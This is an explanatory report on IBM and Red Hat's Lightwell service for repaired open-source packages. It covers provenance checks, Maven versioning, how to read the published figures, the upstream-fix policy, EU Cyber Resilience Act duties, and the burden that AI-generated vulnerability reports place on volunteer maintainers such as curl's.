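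ReversingLabs, a software security company, writes in its customer documentation that verifying one of its signed provenance records confirms that the expected build system produced the file and that nobody has modified it since. The same reasoning applies to Lightwell, so if an attacker broke into the server that hosts the packages and swapped in a malicious one, the signature check should catch it.

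Red Hat's setup guide says Lightwell's packages meet Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of rules for protecting the build process from tampering. At Level 3, builds can't interfere with one another, and the instructions for building a package can't access the key that signs its provenance record. This makes it much harder for someone to slip code in during the build.

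In a set of training slides, Red Hat (2025) compares an SBOM to a detailed list of ingredients. If someone discovers a flaw in another package that the library uses, the insurer can search its SBOMs and find every affected application in minutes. According to Red Hat, a Java package's SBOM is in a separate file next to the package, while a Python package's SBOM is inside the package itself.

Suppose Red Hat ships patch B by mistake. The signature is valid, because Red Hat built the package and nobody has changed it. The provenance record is accurate, and the SBOM correctly lists version 1.4.2 with Red Hat's first set of patches. The attacker can still overwrite the insurer's old claims. Signatures and SBOMs protect against tampering and help with record-keeping, but they don't show that the fix works.

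Red Hat's advisories for security scanners have the same limit. One format, VEX, lets a supplier state whether a known flaw affects a particular product. Red Hat writes these statements itself, so a scanner that relies on them would mark the insurer's flaw as fixed even with patch B installed. Hicks told CRN that most customers probably won't know how to read VEX data, and recommended an IBM product, Concert, which can read it.

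### How the insurer's build tool gets the fix

The repaired package would be version 1.4.2.rhlw-00001 under the naming scheme in Red Hat's *Remediated repository version suffixes*. The insurer builds its application with Maven, a common Java build tool. Red Hat's *Configure your Java build tool to use the Lightwell Network repository* explains how to add the Remediated repository's address and the customer's login details to Maven's settings.

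To install the fix, someone also has to change the version number in the application's build file. The file still specifies version 1.4.2, and Maven treats 1.4.2 and 1.4.2.rhlw-00001 as different versions. Until the number is changed, Maven will keep downloading the vulnerable package from the public registry. The build will succeed and the application will work, but the insurer will get no warning that the fix is missing.

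Red Hat's configuration instructions tell customers to add the repaired package to their project and then check that the suffix appears. They are more accurate than its lifecycle page, which says customers "automatically receive" newly published packages. That could be true if a customer's build file accepts a range of versions or another tool updates the version numbers. But a customer that accepts a range hasn't pinned its version, and pinned versions are the reason to buy Lightwell.

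Installing the fix is harder if another package brought in the library, because the library isn't in the build file and the insurer has to add a line that overrides the version. A large application may also contain several copies of the library, and missing one leaves the flaw in place. Red Hat's *Get started with Lightwell Network* recommends a tool called Lightwell Lens, which analyzes an application's dependencies and shows which ones the catalog covers.

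After that, the insurer rebuilds the application, tests it and installs it on its servers. Hellekson warns that customers can be slow to do this, giving the example of one that gets a certified fix in 24 hours and then takes six to nine months to put it into production. He advises any organization that needs more than a couple of weeks to review its process.

A staged demonstration from Red Hat shows how the company would like this to work. Automated tools apply 298 patches across 29 applications, merging 286 automatically and leaving 12 for a person to approve. The demonstration ends with the line "90 days to 9 minutes", but the applications are made up, so the times aren't evidence of how long real customers take.

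When Red Hat fixes a second flaw in version 1.4.2, it releases 1.4.2.rhlw-00002, and the insurer has to change the version number, rebuild and test again. Hicks expects "a constant churn" as the catalog grows, with Red Hat changing existing packages while it adds new ones. Automatic merging would keep up with these releases, but it would also install any faulty patch in every application within minutes.

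### Packages, patches and flaws

IBM and Red Hat have reported Lightwell's output in several units:

| When in 2026 | Figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | More than 6,500 | Repaired dependencies in the launch catalog |
| IBM's summer earnings call | More than 7,500 | Open-source patches available to customers |
| 4 August | More than 8,000 | Package versions in the catalog |
| 6 October | More than 400 | Previously unknown flaws repaired in Java libraries |

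The unpacking library shows why these numbers can't be added together. If Red Hat fixes the file-name flaw in versions 1.4.2, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0, it has repaired one flaw in one library, written three patches and published three package versions. If it then fixes a second flaw in 1.4.2 only, the totals become two flaws and four patches, but the catalog still covers three versions of the library.

In its demonstration, Red Hat counts a patch each time an application needs one, so 14 CVEs lead to 298 patches, or about 21 per flaw. Reading "7,500 patches" as 7,500 flaws could therefore overstate the number of flaws by a factor of 20 or more.

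The first three figures are probably one running total under different names, since they rise steadily over four weeks and each would make sense as the size of the catalog. Adding them would count the same packages up to three times. CRN reports that the 7,500 excludes about 30,000 packages for Linux and other products in IBM's portfolio, which IBM and Red Hat would maintain even without Lightwell.

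The October figure excludes all flaws that already had a CVE, which may account for most of the catalog, so it doesn't show that output fell from 8,000 to 400. IBM didn't update the size of the catalog in its October announcement.

Hall (2026), in *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities*, reports that the advance copy of the press release on Friday, 2 October gave the number as 300, and that by Monday morning it was 400. The count had taken about two months to climb from 64 to 300, so Red Hat probably finished checking a large batch or updated an old count over the weekend. The jump is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI finds flaws, though Hall takes it as proof of that speed.

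### Whether Lightwell covered Python at launch

Lightwell covered Python at launch, although probably not much of it. The July announcement and the setup guide from Red Hat both include Python, while Rudra still had it on the roadmap in October. Red Hat's *Lightwell Network Demo* supports the July account by showing the Python repositories, using a library called cryptography as its example. Duffy also said on 1 July that her colleagues were working on both Java and Python.

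According to IBM's product page, Lightwell's initial focus includes Java, with expansion planned to Python, JavaScript and Go. Red Hat's help page offers downloadable vulnerability data only for Java.

These accounts are consistent if the Python repositories opened in July with a small number of packages and the roadmap refers to fuller coverage. The setup guide and the demonstration are evidence that the repositories existed, and they outweigh a one-line summary of a roadmap that suggests otherwise. Neither the guide nor the demonstration shows how many repaired Python packages the repositories contained, so the launch catalog could have been almost entirely Java.

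### What outsiders can check

To test Red Hat's repairs, people outside the companies would need to know which flaws it fixed. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Java library vulnerabilities* that the October announcement names no libraries and gives no CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame for the 400. Withholding some of this is reasonable, because publishing a library's name and the nature of its flaw before most users can install a fix would help attackers. But the companies also left out severity totals and the number of libraries, which would reveal very little.

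The announcement also gives no figures for how many patches failed testing, how many Red Hat withdrew or replaced after release, or how long a typical repair took. Hellekson's 24 hours is only an illustration. Members can see when a package goes from rhlw-00001 to rhlw-00002, but Red Hat raises the number with each new set of security patches, so a higher number could mean either a fix for a new flaw or a correction to a faulty patch.

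Hicks told CRN that AI is very good at finding flaws but that truly fixing them is "an incredibly challenging space". He also said that Lightwell has "gotten to quality". Admitting that fixes are hard goes against his commercial interest, so that statement is easier to believe. His statement about quality is a sales claim, which Red Hat could support by publishing its rates of failed and replaced patches.

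Members can test the fixes more easily than the public because they receive the source code. A bank with a good security team could take fifty repaired packages, write new variations of each attack and count how many succeed. Once a flaw is public, anyone could also compare the upstream project's final fix with the one Red Hat submitted. If the two differ, either Red Hat missed something or the maintainers preferred another design, and their discussion would often show which.

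## How fixes return to the original projects

IBM and Red Hat promise to send Lightwell's fixes back to the projects the code came from. In the July launch announcement, IBM describes an "upstream-always" model of submitting security fixes to the original project "for review and acceptance".

The promise covers only the submission, because the maintainers decide what happens next. An engineer usually submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can discuss, edit, merge into the project's code or close. Even after they merge it, most users have to wait for a new release and then upgrade to it, since build tools normally download releases rather than the latest source code.

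"Upstream-always" is also a weaker promise than "upstream first", an older open-source rule under which a company gets a change into the original project before shipping it to customers. Red Hat says Lightwell's fixes will go upstream, but doesn't promise they will go there before customers get them.

### What the policy commits Red Hat to

In *Scope of Coverage*, the policy for Lightwell Network, Red Hat commits to submitting security fixes to "current upstream open source projects" and to maintaining any fix a project doesn't accept "until such time when an applicable security fix is accepted upstream".

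"Current" could mean projects that are still active or the newest version of each project. Either way, Red Hat doesn't have to offer the maintainers a backport for a version they have abandoned. That's reasonable, since most projects maintain only their newest version and perhaps one or two older ones, and would have nowhere to put a patch for any other version.

"Applicable" is harder to interpret. Suppose Red Hat finds a second flaw in the invented unpacking library that affects every version. A zip file can contain a link, a small file that points to another folder. An attacker makes a zip file containing a link called `reports` that points to `/app`, followed by a file called `reports/config.xml`. That file's location appears to be inside `/app/in`, so the check in version 3 allows it. But the operating system follows the link, and the attacker's file overwrites the application's settings.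 Red Hat writes a fix for version 3 and a backport for version 1.4.2, which the insurer uses.

If the maintainers accept the version 3 fix, Red Hat's commitment to maintain the backport may or may not end, because the accepted fix deals with the same flaw but doesn't work on 1.4.2. If the commitment lasts until there is an accepted fix that works on 1.4.2, Red Hat has to keep maintaining its own. If it lasts only until version 3 is safe, Red Hat can stop, even though the insurer can't use version 3.

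Red Hat would probably keep maintaining the backport anyway, because the service exists to sell fixes for old versions. Still, a customer that plans to stay on 1.4.2 for years should ask Red Hat to confirm the narrow reading in writing.

The policy doesn't commit Red Hat to publishing its backports, so anyone who runs 1.4.2 without a subscription would have to adapt the public version 3 fix themselves.

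### If the project accepts the fix

Once the maintainers merge the version 3 fix, they become responsible for keeping it working as they change the library. Anyone who upgrades gets the fix for free. Red Hat can drop its separate patch for version 3, though it still maintains the backport for 1.4.2.

This is the best result for the public, and it suits Red Hat too. Duffy said on Open Source Security that maintenance is easier when the upstream community can share it, and that Red Hat tries to carry as few of its own patches as possible.

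Maintainers may accept a fix some time before they release it. If they merge it in March and publish their next release in June, the public can't download a fixed package until June. Red Hat's policy refers to acceptance, so a strict reading would let the company stop maintaining its own fix in March. Red Hat would have little reason to do so, but the policy would be better if it said "released" instead of "accepted".

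### If the project rejects the fix

Some rejections are easy to deal with. Duffy pointed out that projects have their own rules for formatting code and dividing up changes, so a correct fix may only need tidying before Red Hat resubmits it.

The maintainers may also want to fix the flaw differently. Suppose Red Hat's patch skips any link in a zip file and unpacks the rest, while the maintainers would rather refuse the whole file. They write and release their own fix. The public still benefits, because Red Hat's report led to a fix in the project itself.

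Red Hat's customers, however, are left with a fork, which Duffy said "has its own risks". When the insurer upgrades to version 3, zip files that used to unpack will fail. Red Hat could change its backport to match the maintainers' fix, but then the insurer would have to retest its application now.

The worst rejection is when the maintainers don't consider the problem a flaw. They might say that the library is meant only for files from trusted sources. The project then releases no fix, and Red Hat has to carry its patch for both versions as long as it covers the library. Other users may be able to copy the patch if Red Hat submitted it publicly. But people often report security flaws privately, so the public might never see a rejected fix.

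Duffy accepts that the maintainers have the final say because they are responsible for the code. Red Hat can therefore promise to submit a good fix, but it can't promise that the public will get it.

### If the maintainers are slow to answer

Red Hat maintains the fix itself while it waits for the project's maintainers to accept it. Subscribers can install the fix in the meantime, but everyone else has to wait for the maintainers or write their own. If the maintainers change the surrounding code before then, the patch may no longer fit, and someone will have to rework it.

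Roughly 4,460 of Project Glasswing's reports to maintainers still had no known patch by November, so long waits are likely. Rudra presents Lightwell as a way around such delays. It does let customers avoid them, but it shortens the public's wait only if maintainers find Red Hat's patch easier to handle than a report without one.

The policy sets no deadline for Red Hat to follow up on an unanswered submission or publish the fix itself. A fix could therefore stay in the subscribers' repository for years even if no one rejected it.

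### If nobody maintains the project

Linux Stans' *AI Found 3,900 Critical Open Source Bugs* identifies abandoned projects as a gap in the May announcement. Many applications rely on libraries whose maintainers have burned out or moved on, so nobody is left to merge a fix. Linux Stans warns that separate fixes for these libraries create fragmentation and long-term maintenance work.

The published policy doesn't make clear what happens to fixes for abandoned projects. An abandoned project may not count as a "current" one, in which case Red Hat has nowhere to submit the fix. If nobody can accept a fix, the condition that ends Red Hat's commitment is never met. Read literally, the policy would have Red Hat maintain the fix forever, although it also leaves every repaired package to the company's discretion.

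The public benefits from this arrangement only if Red Hat publishes the repair somewhere else. It could post the patch or release a repaired copy of the library under a new name. Build tools would treat the renamed copy as an unrelated package and wouldn't offer it as an update, so users would have to hear about it and switch. Red Hat could also ask the former maintainers for control of the original project, which would let it release the fix under the old name but make it responsible for the library.

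For a widely used library, any of these would be better than keeping the fix in a private registry, but the policy requires none of them.

### Red Hat's forks

Badani told The Stack that Red Hat doesn't want to own forks while it waits for maintainers who are far behind on pull requests. But every package with a `.rhlw` suffix is a small fork, since Red Hat maintains it separately from the original. The policy commits Red Hat to maintaining more of these forks whenever projects don't accept its fixes.

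Red Hat sells forks of old versions but has good reason to avoid forking current ones, which take more work to maintain. Version 1.4.2 of the unpacking library has stopped changing, so Red Hat can leave its backport alone until someone finds another flaw. Version 3 is still changing, so if the maintainers don't accept the fix, Red Hat's engineers have to check and perhaps rewrite their patch for every new release.

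Even forks that are easy to maintain individually add up to a lot of work, since a new flaw can mean another patch for every old version that Red Hat has repaired. An accepted upstream fix gives Red Hat a sound design to work from, but Red Hat still has to patch the old versions.

IBM's launch announcement also says that the upstream-always model prevents "project fragmentation". It can do that for new versions of a library if the project accepts the fix, but not for old versions, which the project no longer maintains.

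### Red Hat's role in small projects

The Stack asked Badani whether slow projects gave Red Hat an incentive to become more involved in them. He said they did, and that Red Hat might enter communities that "we didn't have as much presence in before". IBM goes further on its product page, listing "upstream co-maintenance" among the jobs of its 20,000 engineers. Co-maintenance normally means sharing responsibility for a project, including reviewing other people's changes and preparing releases.

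A small project could gain a lot from an experienced engineer paid to work on it, who could write missing tests, repair an old build system and publish the releases that a volunteer never gets around to. Duffy said that well-known projects such as curl and the Linux kernel attract plenty of attention from people with AI scanners, while less exciting libraries that companies rely on may need help. Duffy also said that Red Hat already supports some projects by hiring engineers to work on them full-time, sponsoring their foundations or conferences, and helping to develop their plans.

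The help may also change who runs the project. If a volunteer has four hours a week and a Red Hat engineer has forty, the engineer will soon know the code best and make most of the decisions. The old versions that banks use may get more attention than a redesign the volunteer has wanted for years. If the engineer can also merge changes, Red Hat could approve its own fixes, and an accepted fix would no longer mean that an independent maintainer had checked it.

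The project would also be vulnerable if Red Hat left. Duffy said Red Hat supports projects when it has a strategic reason to and its customers are interested. Those interests can change, and a volunteer who has handed over the releases may struggle to take them back.

The offer is probably still worth accepting for a library with one exhausted maintainer. The maintainer could reduce the risks by keeping control of the project's accounts, writing down how to make a release, and asking someone outside Red Hat to review important changes from its engineers.

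So far this is mostly a statement of intent. Badani said only that Red Hat "might" enter new communities, and the companies haven't said which projects have gained a co-maintainer through Lightwell.

### How many fixes projects have accepted

There is no public count of how many of the 400 previously unknown Java flaws have a fix merged upstream. Poireault and Hall both report how many flaws Lightwell has fixed, which shows that Red Hat has repaired its own packages. Rudra says Red Hat is also contributing fixes upstream, but doesn't say how many. The companies also haven't published a list of pull requests, security advisories or project releases that credit Lightwell.

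In August, IBM was already reporting repairs to 64 previously undisclosed flaws, but the Lightwell Network page on Red Hat's customer portal, the obvious place to look for advisories, listed "No current advisories". The empty page is weak evidence that advisories were missing, because Red Hat also offers vulnerability data for Java as a separate download.

A count of the fixes accepted upstream matters more for these 400 flaws than for ordinary backports. When Red Hat backports a published fix, the public can already get the original by upgrading. But if Lightwell fixes a flaw that nobody had reported, the newest public release may remain vulnerable until the maintainers accept Red Hat's fix or write their own.

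Some of the evidence may exist but be hard to find. Maintainers might credit an engineer by name without mentioning Lightwell, or release a fix without saying that it concerns security. Red Hat also has good reason not to name libraries whose users are still exposed.

Red Hat could still publish totals, as Anthropic does for Project Glasswing without naming every affected project. The totals could show how many of the 400 fixes Red Hat has submitted, how many the maintainers have merged or replaced with their own, and how many have appeared in a public release. Without them, readers can't tell whether anyone can download hundreds of the 400 fixes or hardly any.

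### What European law requires

According to Linux Stans, subscribers won't get fixes early, partly because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make "upstream first" a legal obligation. The law requires some companies to share fixes, but it doesn't require them to do so before supplying their customers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Article 13(6) applies to manufacturers, broadly the companies that put such products on the EU market as part of their business. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with them.

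The manufacturer has to report the flaw "upon identifying" it, but Article 13(6) sets no deadline for sharing the fix and doesn't forbid giving it to customers first. A company could therefore comply while sending fixes to paying members before sending them upstream, which is the order Guijarro described to The Stack. The article also doesn't require maintainers to accept the fix.

The duty to report flaws to maintainers doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A separate duty to warn public authorities, rather than maintainers, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give those authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

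According to the Act's introduction, volunteers don't become manufacturers by contributing code to a project that isn't their responsibility, and supplying open-source software without making money from it isn't normally a commercial activity. Most unpaid maintainers therefore have no duties under Article 13(6), though they will receive what it requires manufacturers to send.

Red Hat sells its repaired packages, so it is probably a manufacturer when it supplies them to European customers. It is less clear whether Article 13(6) covers Lightwell's fixes, because the article concerns a component inside a product, whereas a repaired library is a modified copy of the whole component. A court or regulator could decide that the original library still counts as a component of Red Hat's package, though this isn't explicit in the text.

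The Commission's final guidance on the Act may also exempt some old versions from upstream reporting. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw upstream if it no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. Red Hat might argue that this applies to version 1.4.2, which it maintains without the project's help. But it still relies on the project whenever it backports a fix from version 3.

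Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that under the guidance, open-source software must have publicly available source code. Red Hat may therefore be unable to claim the Act's special treatment of open-source software for fixes whose source code only members can see. If Red Hat is the manufacturer, Article 13(9) would also require it to keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it. That would help customers who need to rebuild an old application, but it wouldn't oblige Red Hat to fix new flaws for ten years.

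Lightwell's customers may have duties of their own. Addleshaw Goddard explains that an installed phone app is a product under the Act, but an ordinary website isn't. Suppose a bank finds a flaw in a library inside its phone app after December 2027. Reporting it to the Clearinghouse wouldn't be enough, because Red Hat doesn't maintain the original library. The bank would also have to tell the maintainers, unless it could confirm they already knew. But the duty to share a fix falls on the manufacturer that developed it, so the bank might not have to send them Red Hat's patch.

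The Act does least for abandoned projects, because under the guidance manufacturers don't have to report a flaw upstream when the component no longer has a maintainer. Their duty is less clear when a project doesn't reply. Huehn, in *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, asks whether a company has to keep trying, and reports that lawyers disagreed about such questions.

For projects that are gone or inactive, many of those lawyers favored publishing a repaired copy in a new repository. Companies worry that doing so could make them "open-source software stewards", a legal role with continuing duties. Huehn thinks that publishing the code once wouldn't have that effect. Until regulators settle the question, cautious companies have a reason not to publish these fixes.

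## What work reaches volunteer maintainers

A maintainer who receives a security report has to find out whether the flaw is real and, if it is, fix it, release the fix and tell users. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this work at curl, a data transfer tool and library with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and works on it full-time. For each report he checks the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and writes a public advisory, while keeping the reporter and the rest of curl's security team informed.

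The table shows similar steps for the second flaw in the invented unpacking library, where a link inside a zip file leads outside the intended folder.

| Task | What the maintainer does | What Lightwell could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Builds a zip file with such a link and sees where the files end up | Nearly all of it, by supplying a test that the maintainer can run |
| Judge its severity | Decides whether the library is meant to handle files from strangers | The evidence, but the project decides what the library is for |
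| Find the affected versions | Traces when the faulty code first appeared | All of it |
| Write a patch | Chooses between skipping the link and refusing the whole file | The code and tests, but the project chooses the behavior |
| Review the patch | Checks how the change affects the rest of the library | A first review, but the project has to accept the code |
| Release the fix | Merges it and publishes a new version | The preparation, but publishing needs the project's own account |
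| Write the advisory | Explains the flaw and which versions have it | A draft |
| Answer users | Helps people whose applications break after the upgrade | Questions from its own subscribers |

Lightwell could do most of the investigating and coding, but someone with authority in the project still has to decide what counts as a flaw, choose how the library should behave, merge the change and publish the release. A Red Hat engineer could do those jobs only by becoming a maintainer. Review is also hard to rush, because a backport or fix can pass its tests and still leave the flaw unfixed.

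### How AI changed the load

By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day on average. Stenberg put this at four to five times the 2024 rate and double the 2025 rate. The team tries to handle reports as fast as they arrive, because a growing backlog of unchecked reports is itself a strain. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, wrote that he was now working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

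Other well-known projects had similar trouble. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said in August that its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

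These are famous projects written mostly in C. Duffy said on Open Source Security that such projects draw more AI scanning than the duller libraries Lightwell is meant to help. A small Java library may have received far fewer reports than curl over the same year, but it may also have only one maintainer with a few free evenings, so a handful of reports could take up all of that time.

Many packages have only one maintainer, according to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the security company Sonatype that up to 15% of the open-source components in companies' dependencies have reached the end of their life, with nobody left to patch them. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, 60% of the more than 400 maintainers who responded called themselves unpaid hobbyists. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers, so it had a commercial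 interest in the subject, and people who answer such surveys may not be typical. The survey also came before most of the rise in AI reports. Still, it suggests that Stenberg, who has paying customers and a team, is better placed than most maintainers.

### False reports and valid ones

In 2025 maintainers mostly complained about "AI slop", long and confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Because of it, the curl project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. The reports later got better, and Stenberg dates the change at curl to about March. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Poireault that maintainers were now facing an influx of real findings.

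"Real" covers a lot of ground, though. Stenberg (2026) gives the results for one batch of 45 AI findings in curl:

- 5 were security flaws
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 weren't bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, but only five were the kind of problem they were reported to be. That 11% success rate was below curl's average for 2026, but an ordinary week could be similar. The team confirmed one of the seven reports that arrived in one week of April, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Stenberg still considered the quality high. Many of the rejected reports described ordinary bugs, and several recent ones were caused by unclear documentation.

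Disproving a false report can take a maintainer hours if the report is long and plausible. A valid report requires the work in every row of the table, so better reports have meant more work, even though they are also more useful. Duplicates take less time, but someone has to read each one closely enough to recognize it.

The number of confirmed flaws at curl has kept rising. In May the team had 12 waiting for the next release, already a project record, with half the release cycle still to go. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22. One was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, and the team brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it. A maintainer who had stopped reading AI reports over the summer could have missed an important one.

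### Google's suspended bounty

Google's experience was closer to the old complaint. It paid bounties of $100 to $31,337 for flaws in its own open-source projects, which include the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting new reports of flaws in these projects. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

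The suspension is narrower than the headlines suggest. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google still accepts reports in the program's supply-chain category and will process everything already submitted. Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, Google had halted AI-generated submissions to the same program some months earlier, a milder step that evidently didn't solve the problem.

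Money is one likely reason Google got mostly invalid reports while curl's were improving. Google's rewards of up to $31,337 make it worth trying a hundred doubtful findings, whereas curl no longer pays anything. The file-sharing project Nextcloud also blamed invalid AI reports when it suspended its payments, according to heise online's *Due to AI*, and it now ignores reports that people haven't checked by hand. But rewards don't explain everything. HackerOne, the company behind the Internet Bug Bounty, said it paused that program because findings had outgrown the capacity to fix them. The JavaScript platform Node.js lost the funding for its rewards as a result.

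Google's reviewers include paid engineers at one of the world's richest companies. If they couldn't keep up with these reports, a volunteer who receives the same kind is unlikely to. Google's figures don't show how many volunteers receive such reports, since people send most of them in the hope of a reward.

### A month without reports

The curl maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July 2026. They called it the "summer of bliss" and told anyone visiting their reporting page to come back in August. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address anyway, and he ignored the email.

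Stenberg judged the month a success, and possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. Some traveled, and others returned to work that security reports had pushed aside, such as reviewing queued pull requests and filling gaps in the documentation. Paying customers kept their support throughout. No new companies bought support contracts to cover the month, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

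Issues and pull requests piled up during the pause because people were on vacation, although the team later brought them back to normal levels. Stenberg also expected a rush of saved-up reports in August, and he couldn't rule out that attackers had gained an advantage. Because curl can assign its own CVE numbers, it is required to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg decided to risk breaking this rule because the body above curl could assign a number in an emergency, which turned out not to be necessary.

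How the maintainers used their free time is useful evidence about Lightwell. A month earlier, Stenberg had apologized to curl's mailing list because security reports had kept him from reviewing and merging other people's changes (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). The same few people would have to review a Lightwell patch for a project like curl.

### Whether Lightwell reduces the work

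Poireault credits IBM and Red Hat with building processes that check that flaws are real and spare maintainers noisy or inaccurate reports. If those processes work, a maintainer gets a report of a confirmed flaw, with a test that shows it and a patch, from a company whose name makes the report easier to trust. But Lightwell could find and fix flaws much faster than a small team can review the patches.

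Both can be true, depending on which flaws Lightwell reports. Suppose a bare report of a real flaw costs a maintainer five hours, three to reproduce it and write a patch, and two to review and release the fix and publish the advisory. A good Lightwell submission removes the first three hours. These numbers are invented, but they show where the balance lies:

- If someone else would have reported the flaw anyway, Lightwell saves the maintainer three hours.
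- If nobody would have reported it, Lightwell adds two hours.

If Lightwell reports ten flaws that others would have reported and ten that they wouldn't have, the maintainer saves 30 hours of work and takes on 20, a net saving of ten hours. If it reports five of the first kind and fifteen of the second, the maintainer saves 15 hours but takes on 30. Under these assumptions, Lightwell adds to the maintainer's work when it reports more than three new flaws for every two that others would have reported.

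The 400 flaws in Java libraries were all previously unknown, but they may not all be additions to the maintainers' work. The duplicates on the Linux list suggest that people with similar tools soon find the same flaws, so many of the 400 might have reached the maintainers within months as bare reports. Others might never have reached them. Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. A bank in that position might send the maintainers a bare report or do nothing.

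Extra work can be worthwhile. If Lightwell finds a dangerous flaw that nobody else would have reported, the benefit to everyone who uses the library outweighs two hours of a volunteer's time, though the volunteer still has to give up those hours.

Lightwell also can't filter reports that don't pass through it. A student with an AI scanner and no connection to Red Hat will still send reports directly to the project. So Lightwell could spare maintainers the false reports its customers would have sent, but probably not most of the AI slop they receive.

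Checking reports first doesn't clear a backlog by itself, either. Anthropic's Project Glasswing dashboard for 2 November 2026 showed that nearly all the findings outside firms had reviewed were real, but only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. Some reports were recent and some hadn't been reviewed, but inaccurate reports clearly weren't the only thing delaying fixes.

An attached patch should help more, if maintainers can use it. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, just over half of those without further changes. This high rate suggests that projects don't reject AI-assisted code on sight. But developers often used the tool to tidy code, write tests and update documentation, and such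 changes are easier to approve than a security fix from a stranger. The merge rate also doesn't measure how long each review took, so maintainers could merge every Lightwell patch and still spend much of their free time reviewing them.

Duffy acknowledged on the podcast that even company-backed projects don't budget time to review 100 pull requests in a week, and that AI can produce that many in a couple of hours. Writing a patch used to show that the sender cared enough to do some work. Now, she said, people send huge changes that ignore a project's rules, and some projects automatically close anything they can tell a human didn't file. She argues that Red Hat can train its agents to be easier on upstream projects and bring in people who know how to work with those projects. The plan is sensible, and Red Hat has more experience with it than most companies.

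Google's choices slightly support sending patches rather than reports. When it stopped taking reports, it pointed researchers to another program that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. But Google, unlike a volunteer project, employs people to review those improvements.

The most useful evidence would be the hours maintainers spend on each Lightwell submission, including time spent on questions and rejected patches, compared with the hours they spend on ordinary reports of similar flaws. The number of patches each project receives would also be useful. Four hundred flaws spread evenly over 200 libraries would be two each, which most maintainers could manage. Spread over ten libraries, they would be 40 each, more than curl planned to fix in its October release.

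Red Hat could then test the effect on maintainers' whole workload. It could offer help to a random half of a group of similar libraries first and to the rest six months later, while tracking reports, review hours and unmerged patches in both halves. If Lightwell reduces work, maintainers in the first half should spend less time on security without accumulating more unmerged patches. Asking them whether they want to keep receiving the patches would take less effort and be nearly as informative.

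### What maintainers have said about Lightwell

Statements from maintainers who have received a Lightwell patch are hard to find. As Pogorelec reports, IBM and Red Hat didn't say which libraries had the 400 flaws, so outsiders can't work out which maintainers to ask. Some maintainers may also be keeping quiet until users have had time to install the fixes.

Josh Bressers, who hosts Open Source Security, called the service "a cool project" and said he was excited to see where it went. He had also been receiving a great many AI-written reports, and he found their length almost infuriating. He said maintainers would burn out and quit if nothing changed. His support is worth something because he knows the problem well, but he used to work at Red Hat, is a friend of Duffy's, and wasn't speaking from experience of reviewing Lightwell patches.

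Torvalds's remark about the Linux security list, made on 17 May, and Stenberg's *The pressure*, published on 26 May, were not responses to Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat announced on 28 May. Google was explaining the problems of its own bounty, not Lightwell.

Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to fund it so the project could pay more developers to share the work, and he thought it was already a little late for short-term help. Lightwell offers patches and engineers' time, which could help a project that has nobody to write fixes but would do less for one that is short of trusted reviewers. The curl developers also sell backports of security fixes for any version a customer chooses. If Lightwell ever covers curl, Red Hat will compete with the maintainers for that work.

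*Interview with a Maintainer* (Nesbitt, 2026), a satire written as a podcast transcript, raises a similar worry. A security company publicizes a flaw in a library, and the library's maintainer rushes out a fix. The company's sales team then offers her users a "hardened" version of the library, which as far as she can tell is her own code with her own patches. The company and the library are invented, so the story isn't evidence of how any real company behaves. Lightwell writes new fixes of its own, but when it backports a published fix, part of what it sells is also work that the maintainers have already done.

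### What maintainers and users owe each other

Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers could ignore every security report, but that they felt responsible for fixing the software they had helped put on so many devices. Programmers have long argued about whether maintainers have this duty.

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, wrote an essay called *Open Source Is Not About You*. Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), in *Who Is Open Source About?*, summarizes it as a story about gifts. The maintainer makes something and gives it away, and a few users contribute something in return. Users should be grateful and have no right to complain. Lefkowitz is arguing against Hickey, so Hickey might not put it this way. But Lefkowitz agrees that volunteers don't owe free help to users who demand it.

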